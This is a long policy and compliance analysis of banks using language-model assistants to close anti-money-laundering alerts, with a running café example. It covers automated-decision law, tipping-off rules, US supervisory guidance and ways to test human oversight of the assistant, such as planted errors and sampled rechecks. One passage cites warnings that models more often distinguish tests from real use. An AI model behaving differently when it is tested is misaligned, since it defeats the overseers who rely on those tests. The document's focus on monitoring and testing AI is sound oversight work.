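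The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to Annex III systems, which would include a bank's credit-scoring system, and the second to AI in products such as machinery.

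### Britain's right to challenge

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but a bank assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations specifying cases in which human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful.

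The larger change is to the rules that apply once a decision counts as automated. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO describing a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". In most cases, a British bank may let software freeze an account without human involvement, provided the bank tells the customer about the decision, lets them respond and contest it, and offers human intervention.

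Two restrictions remain. Automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, need explicit consent or a strong public interest. And a bank can't automate a significant decision if its legal basis for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", a list of approved purposes that includes preventing crime. A bank might naturally choose that basis for transaction monitoring without realising that it could make an automatic freeze unlawful. To automate the freeze, the bank would need another basis, such as its legal duty to monitor transactions.

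| | Article 22 of the EU's GDPR | Article 76(5) of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation | Articles 22A–22D of the UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| May software alone close the café's account? | Only under one of three exceptions | No | Usually, with safeguards |
| Does careful human review take the decision outside the rule? | Yes, unless an earlier output such as a score was already the decision | No | Yes |
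| What can the owner ask for? | Human intervention, a hearing and a challenge, or the safeguards in the authorising law | An explanation and a challenge, except in relation to a report | Information, a hearing, human intervention and a challenge |
| When does it apply? | Since May 2018 | From 10 July 2027 | Since 5 February 2026 |

### What a reviewer has to do for the review to count

The ICO's draft guidance gives the most detailed account of meaningful involvement. The reviewer should:

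- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to each decision about a person. If a bank checks one automatic freeze in twenty, the other nineteen have had no human involvement, and the ICO states that such spot checks aren't sufficient. The people who designed the system or set its thresholds don't count as human involvement either, because they did that work long before anyone looked at the café.

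A decision also counts as automated if a person reviews it only after it takes effect. If a bank's system freezes an account at once and an analyst reviews the freeze the next morning, the bank has still taken an automated decision. Speed may justify this when money is about to leave the country, but the bank then has to provide the safeguards, and the morning review doesn't replace them.

Suppose instead that the assistant recommends freezing the café's account, and an analyst reads the summary and accepts the recommendation within 20 seconds. The analyst had the authority to refuse and reviewed the recommendation before it took effect. But if the summary omitted the card takings and the analyst never opened the records, it is hard to argue that the analyst took the relevant data into account. The ICO's list doesn't mention time, but an analyst needs enough time to meet its last criterion,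 considering the relevant data.

The guidance also distinguishes automated decisions from rules that a person has already set. When a shop's system rejects a type of card the shop doesn't accept, a person made that decision in advance. By the same logic, a rule that holds every transfer above a fixed amount to a particular country may not involve an automated decision at all. But a language model that judges a transfer suspicious based on the account owner's history plainly makes its own evaluation. A bank that replaces old rules with an assistant could therefore become subject to the law even if outcomes for customers stay the same.

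All this could change, because ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as a draft for consultation that will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising from 13 November, still listed the regulator's guidance on the subject as forthcoming. The ICO has also been collecting evidence on AI agents, including on logging and on who is legally responsible for the data, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). Clearer rules seem necessary, because ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

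### Reasons for the customer and the ban on tipping off

A customer can challenge a decision only if they know something about the reasons for it. In a 2025 case from Austria, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer was entitled to a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied" that was clear enough to show which personal data the system used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. It may help to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result.

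For the café, that might mean telling the owner that the bank would not have frozen the account if fewer than four deposits had been between $7,000 and $10,000. This would explain the freeze clearly to an innocent owner, but it would be just as useful to a launderer trying to avoid one.

Anti-money-laundering law also prohibits banks from warning customers, which is known as tipping off. Under Article 73 of the EU regulation, a bank and its staff may not tell a customer that they have filed a report or are going to. They also may not disclose that they are assessing, or have assessed, the customer's transactions for suspicion. So the ban covers the review of the alert, even if the analyst finds nothing suspicious.

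The exception in Article 76(5) resolves only part of this conflict. Consider three outcomes for the café:

- The bank files a report and leaves the account open. The owner has no right to an explanation of the report, so the two rules agree.
- The bank files a report and closes the account. The owner may ask why the account closed, but the honest answer is also the content of the report. Much depends on how broadly the courts read "in relation to a report".
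- The bank files nothing but closes the account because it finds the cash too risky. There is no report, so the exception doesn't obviously apply, but the bank still can't tell the owner that it assessed the deposits for suspicion.

The last case is the most awkward, because the bank had too little reason to report the person who gets no proper answer. The bank can give reasons from its ordinary checks, for example that the owner never sent the invoices it asked for, but only if these were among its real reasons. If it cites the invoices and conceals the deposits, it hasn't described the procedure it actually applied.

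Refusing to explain can also reveal that a bank has reported a customer. If the bank explains every closed account except those it has reported, a launderer who gets no explanation can guess why. The bank can prevent this by sending the same vague letter to everyone whose account it closes, but then innocent customers don't learn the reasons either.

An independent authority could review the reasons on the customer's behalf. In the Austrian case, the CJEU held that a company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Applying the same approach to information withheld to avoid tipping off would be sensible, but that is an inference from the ruling. The EU anti-money-laundering regulation allows disclosure to "competent authorities", which it defines by their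 role in fighting money laundering, and a data protection authority may not qualify. The GDPR lets lawmakers restrict people's access to their data to protect criminal investigations, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

The UK has the same conflict. The Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence for bank staff to reveal a suspicion report if this is likely to prejudice an investigation, while Article 22C requires banks to give customers information about automated decisions. When a police force makes an automated decision, the 2025 Act lets it withhold the safeguards to avoid prejudicing an investigation, provided a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Article 22C has no equivalent for banks, although exemptions elsewhere in data protection law may help them. The police arrangement would suit banks well, since a person would reconsider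 the decision when the customer can't be told the reasons for it.

From July 2027, EU banks must record each assessment of suspicion, including the information behind it and the result, whether or not they file a report. Unlike American banks, they won't be able to close the café's alert without recording why. A supervisor will be able to read that record, but the café's owner usually won't. If the assistant wrongly describes the owner's deposits as structuring and the bank reports them, the owner can't correct the mistake, so it is up to the bank's staff to find it before filing the report.

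## What do financial supervisors expect of a bank that uses an assistant?

Data protection law gives no remedy when an alert is wrongly closed. The financial supervisor has the job of finding such errors and will hold the bank responsible for them, not the company that sold it the assistant. In the United States, the duty to report falls on the bank whether an analyst, a fixed rule or a language model closed the alert.

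### Who answers for a wrong closure?

Suppose the café is laundering money, and the bank closes the alert because an assistant it bought described the deposits as seasonal trade. The vendor may owe the bank compensation under their contract, but a contract can't transfer the bank's duty to report.

In practice, often nobody answers for a single closure. Examiners would first have to find the alert, and they usually act only on patterns.

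U.S. Bank kept its caps on alerts despite its own test results. It paid $613 million in penalties in 2018, and in 2020 FinCEN fined a former executive $450,000 for failing to fix problems that staff had warned him about. Supervisors can therefore penalize individuals as well as banks for neglected alerts.

Examiners in a case like this want to know how the bank set its limits, what its tests found, who saw the results and what changed afterwards. For an assistant, the rule for which alerts it may close alone corresponds to U.S. Bank's cap, and rechecking a sample of those closures corresponds to the tests. If a bank found that most of its wrong closures involved cash businesses and changed nothing, its conduct would closely resemble U.S. Bank's. This comparison is an inference, because no public enforcement case seems to concern a language-model assistant yet.

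### What the American model guidance leaves out

For 15 years, American examiners had standard guidance for judging banks' models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Under this guidance, banks were to test a model before using it, monitor it afterwards and have independent experts challenge it. In a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering systems, the agencies explained that the guidance wasn't law and that banks could apply it flexibly.

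On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance and withdrew the 2021 statement, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, excludes generative AI and AI agents from its scope, and a footnote describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, repeats this exclusion.

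The guidance also excludes simple rules, so it covers only part of what happens to the café's alert.

| What handles the café's alert | Does the 2026 guidance cover it? |
|---|---|
| A rule that flags cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000 | Usually not |
| A statistical model that compares the café with similar businesses | Yes |
| A language model that summarises the alert or recommends closing it | No |

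The rule might be covered if the bank used statistics to choose its thresholds, because the exclusion applies only to rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use.

Excluding language models from the guidance makes only a limited difference, because the guidance isn't enforceable even where it applies. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it, but they can still act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. The footnote that excludes generative AI also tells banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for whatever the guidance doesn't cover. A bank therefore still has to decide how to control its assistant, though it has no official checklist for doing so.

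A bank could apply the guidance to its assistant voluntarily, and much of it would fit. The bank should normally validate the assistant before first using it. If it can't wait, it should limit the assistant's use or monitor it more closely. The people who challenge the model need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

Two parts of the guidance fit less well. "Outcomes analysis" means comparing a model's output with what actually happened, which a bank rarely learns in cases like the café's. The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, but a wrong closure mostly harms people outside the bank. The guidance partly makes up for this by treating models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier than others.

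The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. FIS sells its agent to any American bank, and most American banks are far smaller.

### Which duties still bind an American bank?

The exclusion doesn't affect the laws that made the bank monitor the café in the first place. The bank must still:

- report activity that it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect meets the legal test;
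- maintain procedures "reasonably designed" to ensure that it complies with the Bank Secrecy Act;
- understand its customers, keep risk profiles of them, monitor for suspicious transactions and update its information according to risk.

The last duty would still apply under a change that FinCEN proposed in November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule*, the proposal would reduce repeated checks on who owns a company but keep ongoing due diligence mandatory. The lack of written guidance on language models doesn't excuse a bank whose assistant keeps judging the café against a profile that predates the terrace.

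The second duty is probably the most important for assistants. It requires a sensibly designed procedure, so a bank can break it even if nobody ever identifies a particular missed report. A bank would find it hard to defend an assistant that closes thousands of alerts if no one checks whether it closes the right ones.

### May a bank file a report without a manual investigation?

In one narrow case, the OCC has said yes. The OCC's *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019) answered a bank that wanted to automate its reports on structuring. The bank proposed to work as follows:

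1. Software selects alerts on American consumers that concern only possible structuring.
2. It removes any customer with an earlier SAR, another type of alert, or high-risk activity around the same time, such as wires to certain countries. A person investigates those.
3. For the rest, it fills in the form and the narrative from the bank's records, and the bank files the report without a manual investigation.
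4. If the customer triggers another alert within 90 days, or the police ask for the underlying data, a person reviews the case. Staff also recheck a sample of the filed reports.

The OCC accepted this because identifying structuring takes relatively simple judgement. Several deposits made close together, each just under the threshold, can be an objective reason for suspicion. Activity that departs from a customer's habits might need a manual review, because the bank first has to look for a reasonable explanation.

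The café would not qualify, because the process covered only consumers. Its alert is also harder to assess, because it depends on whether $40,000 in cash makes sense for that business in June.

More importantly, the letter concerns filing reports, not closing alerts. The police can ignore a mistaken report on the café, but if software mistakenly closes the alert, they receive no report. The OCC warned that automating any SAR process could leave suspicious activity unreported because nobody reviewed it more closely. A bank therefore can't cite the letter as permission to let an assistant close alerts, though the letter doesn't forbid it.

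The OCC also declined to waive enforcement while the bank tried out the process, and it left FinCEN to decide whether the process met FinCEN's own rules. The process used fixed data fields, whereas a language model that writes freely can invent a transaction, and the OCC's approval depended on reports that contained all the required information.

Since then, both authorities have remained open to new ways of complying. The OCC's rule *Exemptions to Suspicious Activity Report Requirements* (2022) lets the agency exempt a bank from its SAR regulations on request, including for innovative ways of complying. FinCEN already had that power. A footnote in the guidance that FinCEN (2025) issued with the banking agencies preserves the 2019 letter and banks' ability to use "appropriately tailored automated monitoring systems".

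That footnote is attached to the answer that deposits near $10,000 don't by themselves require a report. The two positions are compatible, since a bank may automate reports it isn't always required to file. But a bank that does so may send the police more weak reports.

### FinCEN's offer to banks that experiment

FinCEN wants banks to worry less about paperwork, including records of decisions not to file suspicious activity reports. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* reports that a Treasury official acknowledged the industry's complaint that documenting these decisions was "increasingly onerous".

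In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader change to the rules on anti-money-laundering programmes. Under the proposal, if a bank had properly established its programme, regulators could take certain supervisory or enforcement actions only for the most serious deficiencies in how the bank carried it out. Banking supervisors would also have to notify and consult FinCEN about significant actions.

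How the new protection applies to a failure involving an assistant would depend largely on whether the bank set up its programme badly or carried it out badly. Suppose a bank lets its assistant close low-risk alerts and has no plan to recheck any of them. An examiner could argue that the bank hadn't properly established its programme, so the protection wouldn't apply. If the bank planned monthly checks but did them carelessly, it would have failed in carrying out the programme, and the examiner would have to show that the failure was among the most serious. This interpretation is based on FinCEN's summary, and the final wording could change it.

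The proposal also encourages new technology. Pillsbury, a law firm, quotes FinCEN's assurance that banks that "responsibly experiment" will face no added risk of significant enforcement "solely based on the use of innovative technologies". The word "solely" means a bank could still face action if the technology failed. According to Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, FinCEN wants to give banks an incentive to use AI and other tools that produce "demonstrable outputs". Because useful reports are easier to demonstrate than correctly closed alerts, the incentive may favour assistants that help banks file reports over ones that close alerts well.

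None of this is in force. The comment period closed on 9 June 2026. In September, American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026), a seminar sponsored by a software vendor, was about preparing for a final rule, and FinCEN does not seem to have issued one since. FinCEN proposed that the rule take effect 12 months after it is issued, so the existing requirements will probably apply until at least late 2027.

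### What OCC examiners may ask about an assistant

On 4 November 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap in the model guidance by giving its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for artificial intelligence (OCC, 2026). The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) calls the OCC the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically for AI, and notes that the framework mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

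Controls should become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports the considerations for higher-consequence uses, which examiners could ask about. They include whether staff have enough information, authority and "practical ability to intervene". An analyst with 20 seconds per alert has little practical ability to intervene.

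Steptoe also reports that validating a system once may not be enough if its output varies or its behaviour changes with new prompts and updates. A bank that buys FIS's agent depends on both FIS and Anthropic, and an update by either could change how the agent describes the café even if the bank changes nothing.

The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* describes four illustrative risk tiers. The lowest is for tools under full human control with no exposure to sensitive data, so an assistant that reads customers' accounts wouldn't belong there. The highest is for partly or fully autonomous systems with a high impact on consumers or on finances. An assistant that closes alerts by itself might belong there even if a wrong closure causes no immediate loss to the customer or the bank, because examiners may also consider the effect on compliance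 and whether the bank can reverse a decision. Reopening the café's alert, for example, wouldn't recover cash that had already gone abroad.

The framework gives a sophisticated model limited to internal drafting as an example of a less risky use. A system that writes alert summaries seems to fit that description, but if a summary leaves out the transfers abroad and the analyst relies on it, the omission effectively determines the outcome of the case. An examiner who looked only at what the assistant was authorised to do would miss this.

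Examiners had started asking about AI before the framework appeared. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June, cites unnamed sources who said the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including customer checks and sanctions screening. The regulators also asked about human oversight, "kill switches", vendors and their subcontractors. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October the questions included whether people stayed involved in key decisions and whether banks could audit an agent's decisions.

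A bank that uses an assistant has reason to keep more records than FinCEN requires. FinCEN doesn't require the bank to write down why it closed the café's alert, but the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says banks should consider keeping records that let them reconstruct significant AI actions. Without a record of the assistant's inputs and output, the bank couldn't show an examiner that the closure was sound. It couldn't reliably recreate the output either, because language models sometimes answer the same question differently.

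### Singapore, Hong Kong, Britain and the EU

Other supervisors also rely mostly on general anti-money-laundering law and add advice on AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI guidelines in November 2025. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority published AI principles in 2019 and a circular on AI in monitoring in 2024. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) must write guidelines on transaction monitoring.

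| | Singapore | Hong Kong | UK | EU, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | The authority's anti-money-laundering notice for banks | Anti-money-laundering ordinance | Money Laundering Regulations 2017 and Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 | Anti-money-laundering regulation |
| Advice | Proposed AI guidelines | AI principles and circular | The FCA's financial crime guide | AMLA's guidelines |
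| Human review | In proportion to the AI's risk | No AI rule specific to alerts | A nominated officer decides whether to report | Required for some decisions about customers |
| Explanations | In proportion to the AI's risk | Enough for the bank to understand the system | No AI-specific rule | Customers may ask, except about reports |
| Testing | Before use, with monitoring afterwards | Before use, with periodic reviews | Independent audit of controls, where the bank's size warrants it | Independent audit of procedures and controls |
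| Vendors | The bank manages the risks | The bank oversees the vendor | The bank stays liable for outsourced customer checks | The bank stays liable, and can't outsource some tasks |

Singapore's proposal comes closest to guidance on assistants, because it covers generative AI and agents as well as statistical models. At a bank like OCBC, it would apply both to the model that scores a suspected money mule and to the one that explains the score, whereas the American guidance would cover only the scoring model. Ignoring the Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines isn't an offence, but the authority can take it into account when assessing a bank's risk.

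Hong Kong encourages the technology. The 2024 circular asked banks to study whether AI could improve their monitoring and to draw up a plan based on the result. But the ordinance requires a bank to examine unusual transactions that have no apparent lawful or economic purpose and to record its findings in writing, whereas an American bank can close the same alert without a note.

Britain places the most pressure on individual employees. Bank staff can go to prison for up to five years for failing to report a suspicion, and the offence also covers people who had reasonable grounds for suspicion but didn't realise it. An analyst who accepts a recommendation to close the café's alert without opening the records that show the transfers abroad could, in principle, be at risk. A court would have to decide whether trusting the assistant was a reasonable excuse. The vendor's engineers don't face this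 risk. The FCA fined Starling in 2024 partly over how it tested its sanctions screening, which shows that a bank in Britain can be penalised for poor testing even without AI rules.

The EU regulation is the most explicit about vendors. A bank that outsources a task remains fully liable for it and must be able to show its supervisor that it understands the provider's approach. It can't outsource decisions on a customer's risk profile or approval of the criteria for detecting suspicious activity. It can outsource the reporting of suspicions only in limited cases within its own group. Buying software isn't necessarily outsourcing, but paying a company like Genpact to do first-level reviews probably is. If the provider's agent in effect decides how risky the café is, a supervisor may question whether the bank still makes that decision itself.

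### Do unclear rules block good tools or let weak ones through?

Banks have long complained that they risk punishment for trying something new. Under the 2011 American guidance, a bank could spend months documenting a model that did better than the rules it replaced. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes that guidance as a defence against bad models and credits its replacement with recognising the risk of not using models. While a bank delays adopting a good assistant, its analysts keep making mistakes that the assistant would have prevented.

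Withdrawing guidance doesn't necessarily solve this. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion article, objects that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about AI agents on their own. A large bank can pay specialists to do that, but a small one may give up on the tool or simply trust the vendor.

Others worry more that examiners' tools are too weak. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. Her concern is much broader than money laundering, but it applies here too. An examiner who must wait for serious harm before objecting will usually act too late on wrong closures, because nobody reports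 the harm they cause. Harker (2026) is less worried, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

Neither side has published evidence on how the rules affect alert assistants. American banks are adopting these assistants despite the uncertainty, so the rules evidently don't block all of them, although no one can count the projects that banks abandoned. For closing alerts, the second worry seems more serious. A bank that rejects a useful assistant notices the cost because it keeps paying for analysts' time, but a bank that uses a poor one saves money and may never notice what it missed.

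More specific rules could ease both problems. The OCC's 2019 letter is a good model. In it, the OCC told one bank which reports it could automate, which cases a person still had to investigate and what to recheck afterwards. No American regulator seems to have published similar guidance on closing alerts.

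## Which forms of oversight can a bank use, and how can it test them?

Without official rules on closing alerts, a bank has to choose its own safeguards and test whether they work. Diaz and colleagues point out that few studies look at how anti-money-laundering staff interact with AI, so published research is of limited help. Experiments in other fields support some safeguards, but the rest are only sensible practice.

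### Replaying old alerts

Before launch, a bank can give the assistant alerts that analysts have already decided and compare its results with theirs. The assistant should have access to the records only as they stood on the day of each alert. Otherwise it may find a later note that reveals the outcome, especially if it retrieves past cases.

The old dispositions may be wrong, so experienced investigators who haven't seen them should decide a sample of the alerts again, including some where the assistant and the first analyst agreed.

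The test set, unlike OCBC's, should include rare laundering methods and false alerts, such as an innocent café whose cash and card takings both doubled. If the assistant wrongly closes 10% of cases involving one method, the bank needs to test 29 cases of that method for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. A bank with only four real examples can make more by altering old files, though invented cases are usually tidier than real ones.

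Some test cases should leave out an important record, to check whether the assistant notices. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and together the systems found 93. All seven errors that every system missed were ones where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. An assistant could similarly fail to notice that nobody had retrieved the café's card takings.

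Passing these tests doesn't guarantee good results in live use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing can't cover every failure of an agent that chooses its own steps. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Their concern is dangerous capabilities, and an alert assistant may never behave differently in a test, but as a precaution a bank can easily present old alerts in the same format as live ones.

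### Running the assistant unseen

The bank can next run the assistant on live alerts without showing analysts its output. When the assistant and an analyst disagree, a third person decides the case without knowing which answer came from the assistant. The assistant can't influence the analysts, and nobody has picked the alerts to make it look good.

HKMA's *AML/CFT Regtech* (2023) describes a Hong Kong bank that trained a statistical model on a year of old alerts and then ran a six-month trial. A six-month trial of a language model may be too short if it runs from October to March, because it would not cover a café's summer trade.

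HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) describes a global bank that had to show several regulators that its new detection model would find risk at least as well as the old system. That would be a reasonable standard for an assistant too, provided the bank applies it to each major laundering method as well as to average performance.

An unseen trial measures the assistant alone. It can't show how analysts will behave once they can read its summaries.

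### Safeguards on the analyst's screen

Links to the records do little to reveal omissions, so the screen should also show evidence against the recommendation and list what is missing, as the prototype by Torres and colleagues does. Their results on synthetic data don't prove that the prototype improves analysts' decisions.

Ordinary software should produce at least part of the list of missing evidence, because a language model might leave items off. For a cash alert, the software could mark the account history, card takings, outgoing payments and due diligence file as "retrieved", "missing" or "out of date".

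Trials in which people decide before seeing advice have had mixed results, and the extra step takes time. A bank could therefore ask analysts for a provisional view only on a small random sample of alerts and on types of alert where mistakes are common. If analysts change 20 of 100 provisional views after seeing the recommendation, investigators can also check whether most of the changes were improvements.

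The screen can also require a one-sentence reason whether the analyst agrees or disagrees with the assistant, so that agreeing takes as much work as disagreeing. This suggestion rests only on common sense, and analysts may end up pasting in the same sentence every time.

### A second reviewer who hasn't read the summary

Quality assurance staff who read the same summary as the first analyst can easily make the same mistake. Suppose the assistant recommends 50 wrong closures and the first analysts catch 60% of them, leaving 20. If quality assurance staff work from the records and catch 60% of those 20, eight remain. If they read the summary instead and catch only 10%, 18 remain.

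These catch rates are invented, and the argument here for an independent second review is based on reasoning rather than a trial with bank staff. The second reviewer also shouldn't know the first analyst's decision. Because this review takes much longer, a bank can usually do it only for a sample.

A second language model could check far more alerts. In Litvak's test, the systems often found different errors, so using several helped. But he didn't count false alarms, and analysts who receive too many may start ignoring warnings. A second model also can't find the transfers abroad if it receives the same incomplete records.

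### Test cases with known errors

A high agreement rate may mean the assistant is good or that analysts have stopped checking its recommendations. The table shows three banks where the assistant recommends closing 8,125 alerts. It assumes that analysts at each bank also overrule 1% of the correct recommendations.

| | Good assistant, careful reviewers | Good assistant, inattentive reviewers | Poor assistant, inattentive reviewers |
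|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Share of them that reviewers catch | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Agreement rate | 98.6% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Wrong closures that remain | 20 | 45 | 180 |

The agreement rates are almost identical, but the third bank is left with nine times as many wrong closures as the first.

A bank can measure the catch rate by slipping alerts with known wrong recommendations into the queue. It could take an old alert that led to a SAR, hide the outcome and write a plausible summary that recommends closing it. For the café, the summary might leave out the transfers abroad. Other test cases should contain false statements, so the bank can see which kind of error analysts miss. Staff must remove each test case after the analyst's decision, before it leads to a second report.

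If a team catches 30 of 50 planted errors, its true catch rate is probably between 45% and 74%. If it catches five, the range is about 3% to 22%. Fifty cases are enough to tell a careful team from an inattentive one, but not to rank individual analysts. The test also doesn't measure how often the assistant is wrong. To learn that, the bank has to recheck real closures.

Planted errors should stay rare, because analysts would probably look harder than usual if a fifth of the queue were planted errors, as radiologists did when half the scans showed cancer. Adding 50 planted errors to 8,125 real closures would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 0.6% to 1.2%.

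The bank also has to decide what counts as catching an error. The experts in *EduPanel* expressed much less agreement with planted errors than with correct AI ratings of teaching videos, but they revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. Someone whose first rating was correct had no reason to change it, so the number of revisions was a poor measure of whether the experts had recognised the errors. For alerts, the final disposition matters most, because an analyst can note that a summary seems incomplete and still wrongly close the alert.

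A catch rate also needs a comparison with unaided work. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) reports such a comparison for people looking for defects in video games. When the AI had misjudged a defect, people using it were right 20.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for people working without it. Unaided people also got most of these cases wrong, so the AI accounts for only part of the low rate. Giving people relevant knowledge as well as the AI raised the 20.3% figure to 27.4%.

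If a bank's analysts catch 40% of the errors planted in the assistant's output, the bank should give the same alerts to colleagues who work without the assistant. If those colleagues also recognise 40% of the suspicious customers, the cases are hard, but if they recognise 80%, the assistant is misleading the analysts who use it.

### Sending some alerts to unaided analysts

The bank can test whether the assistant improves decisions by randomly assigning some real alerts to analysts who work without it. The assignment has to be random because managers might otherwise send these analysts only the easy cases.

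Comparing investigators with and without an assistant doesn't show which part of the assistant helps. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier study that compared five anaesthetists' unaided judgement with their performance using a model and its explanations, because any improvement could have come from the model's prediction alone. A bank could compare three groups of investigators, one with no assistant, one given a summary, and one given a summary and a recommendation.

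Testing with small groups takes time. Suppose 5% of alerts are suspicious, unaided analysts miss 20% of those and assisted analysts miss 9%. The bank would need roughly 100 suspicious alerts in the unaided group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, so it would have to assign about 2,000 alerts to that group. At 500 alerts a month, this would take four months. It would also have to reinvestigate closed alerts from both groups to learn which decisions were wrong.

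### What the usual metrics can show

Most banks can collect the following figures from their software without running an experiment.

| Metric | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | How often the assistant's advice takes effect | Whether the advice was right or anyone checked it |
| Override rate | Whether analysts ever use their authority | Whether they overruled the right cases |
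| Time per alert | That nobody checked, if there was no time to read the records | That a longer review was careful |
| Sources opened | Whether the analyst looked beyond the summary | Whether the analyst read and understood them |
| Wrong closures found later | Real failures and what they have in common | The error rate, unless the bank searched systematically |

*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) lists override analysis among the monitoring that such systems need. The override rate means little unless the bank also rechecks samples of both overruled and accepted recommendations. The share of reviews under 30 seconds would be more informative than the average review time, because a few long investigations can raise the average even when there are hundreds of ten-second approvals.

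Lijo's test of AI reviewers also suggests that a reviewer's choice of sources matters. The reviewer caught a third of the wrong figures with one lookup in the company accounts and all of them with nine. Whenever it opened a line that exposed the error, it fixed the draft.

People may open a record without reading it, so they would probably do worse. If the summary leaves out the café's transfers abroad, an analyst who opens five linked deposit records still won't find them. The bank should therefore track whether analysts open records that the summary doesn't cite. It shouldn't reward them for the number they open, because they would soon learn to click on everything.

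Favourable feedback from analysts is even weaker evidence. OCBC's analysts told Zhang and colleagues that the narratives let them quickly judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. This is convenient, but a misleading narrative could do the most harm at that stage.

### How many closures should a bank recheck?

Suppose 50 of 8,125 closures are wrong, or 0.62%. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them is:

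(1 − 50/8,125)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.16

About one time in six, the bank would find nothing wrong and might conclude that the assistant makes no mistakes. It would need to sample about 486 alerts to have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong closure.

This calculation assumes that whoever rechecks the alerts spots every error. If they spot 60% of errors, the bank needs to recheck about 810 alerts for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If they rely on the assistant's summary and spot only 10%, the bank needs to recheck nearly 4,900.

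Random samples are also poor at revealing patterns. If 40 of the 50 wrong closures are among 400 alerts on cash businesses, a random sample of 486 will contain about 24 of those alerts, including two or three of the wrong closures. A manager could easily mistake them for unrelated slips. If the bank rechecked 29 closed alerts on cash businesses instead, it would have the same 95% chance of finding an error.

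A random sample may include almost no cases from a small group. If four of the other ten errors were among 40 closures for import-export companies, a random sample of 486 would miss all four 78% of the time. Staff could instead recheck all 40 in about 20 hours, at half an hour each.

A bank should therefore target part of its sample at particular customer groups and laundering methods. Obvious candidates are new customers, customers with old due diligence files, and cases the assistant only narrowly decided to close. Some Hong Kong banks already test their monitoring rules in a similar way, according to the HKMA's 2024 guidance. They examine transactions just below the alert threshold to see whether the threshold is too high.

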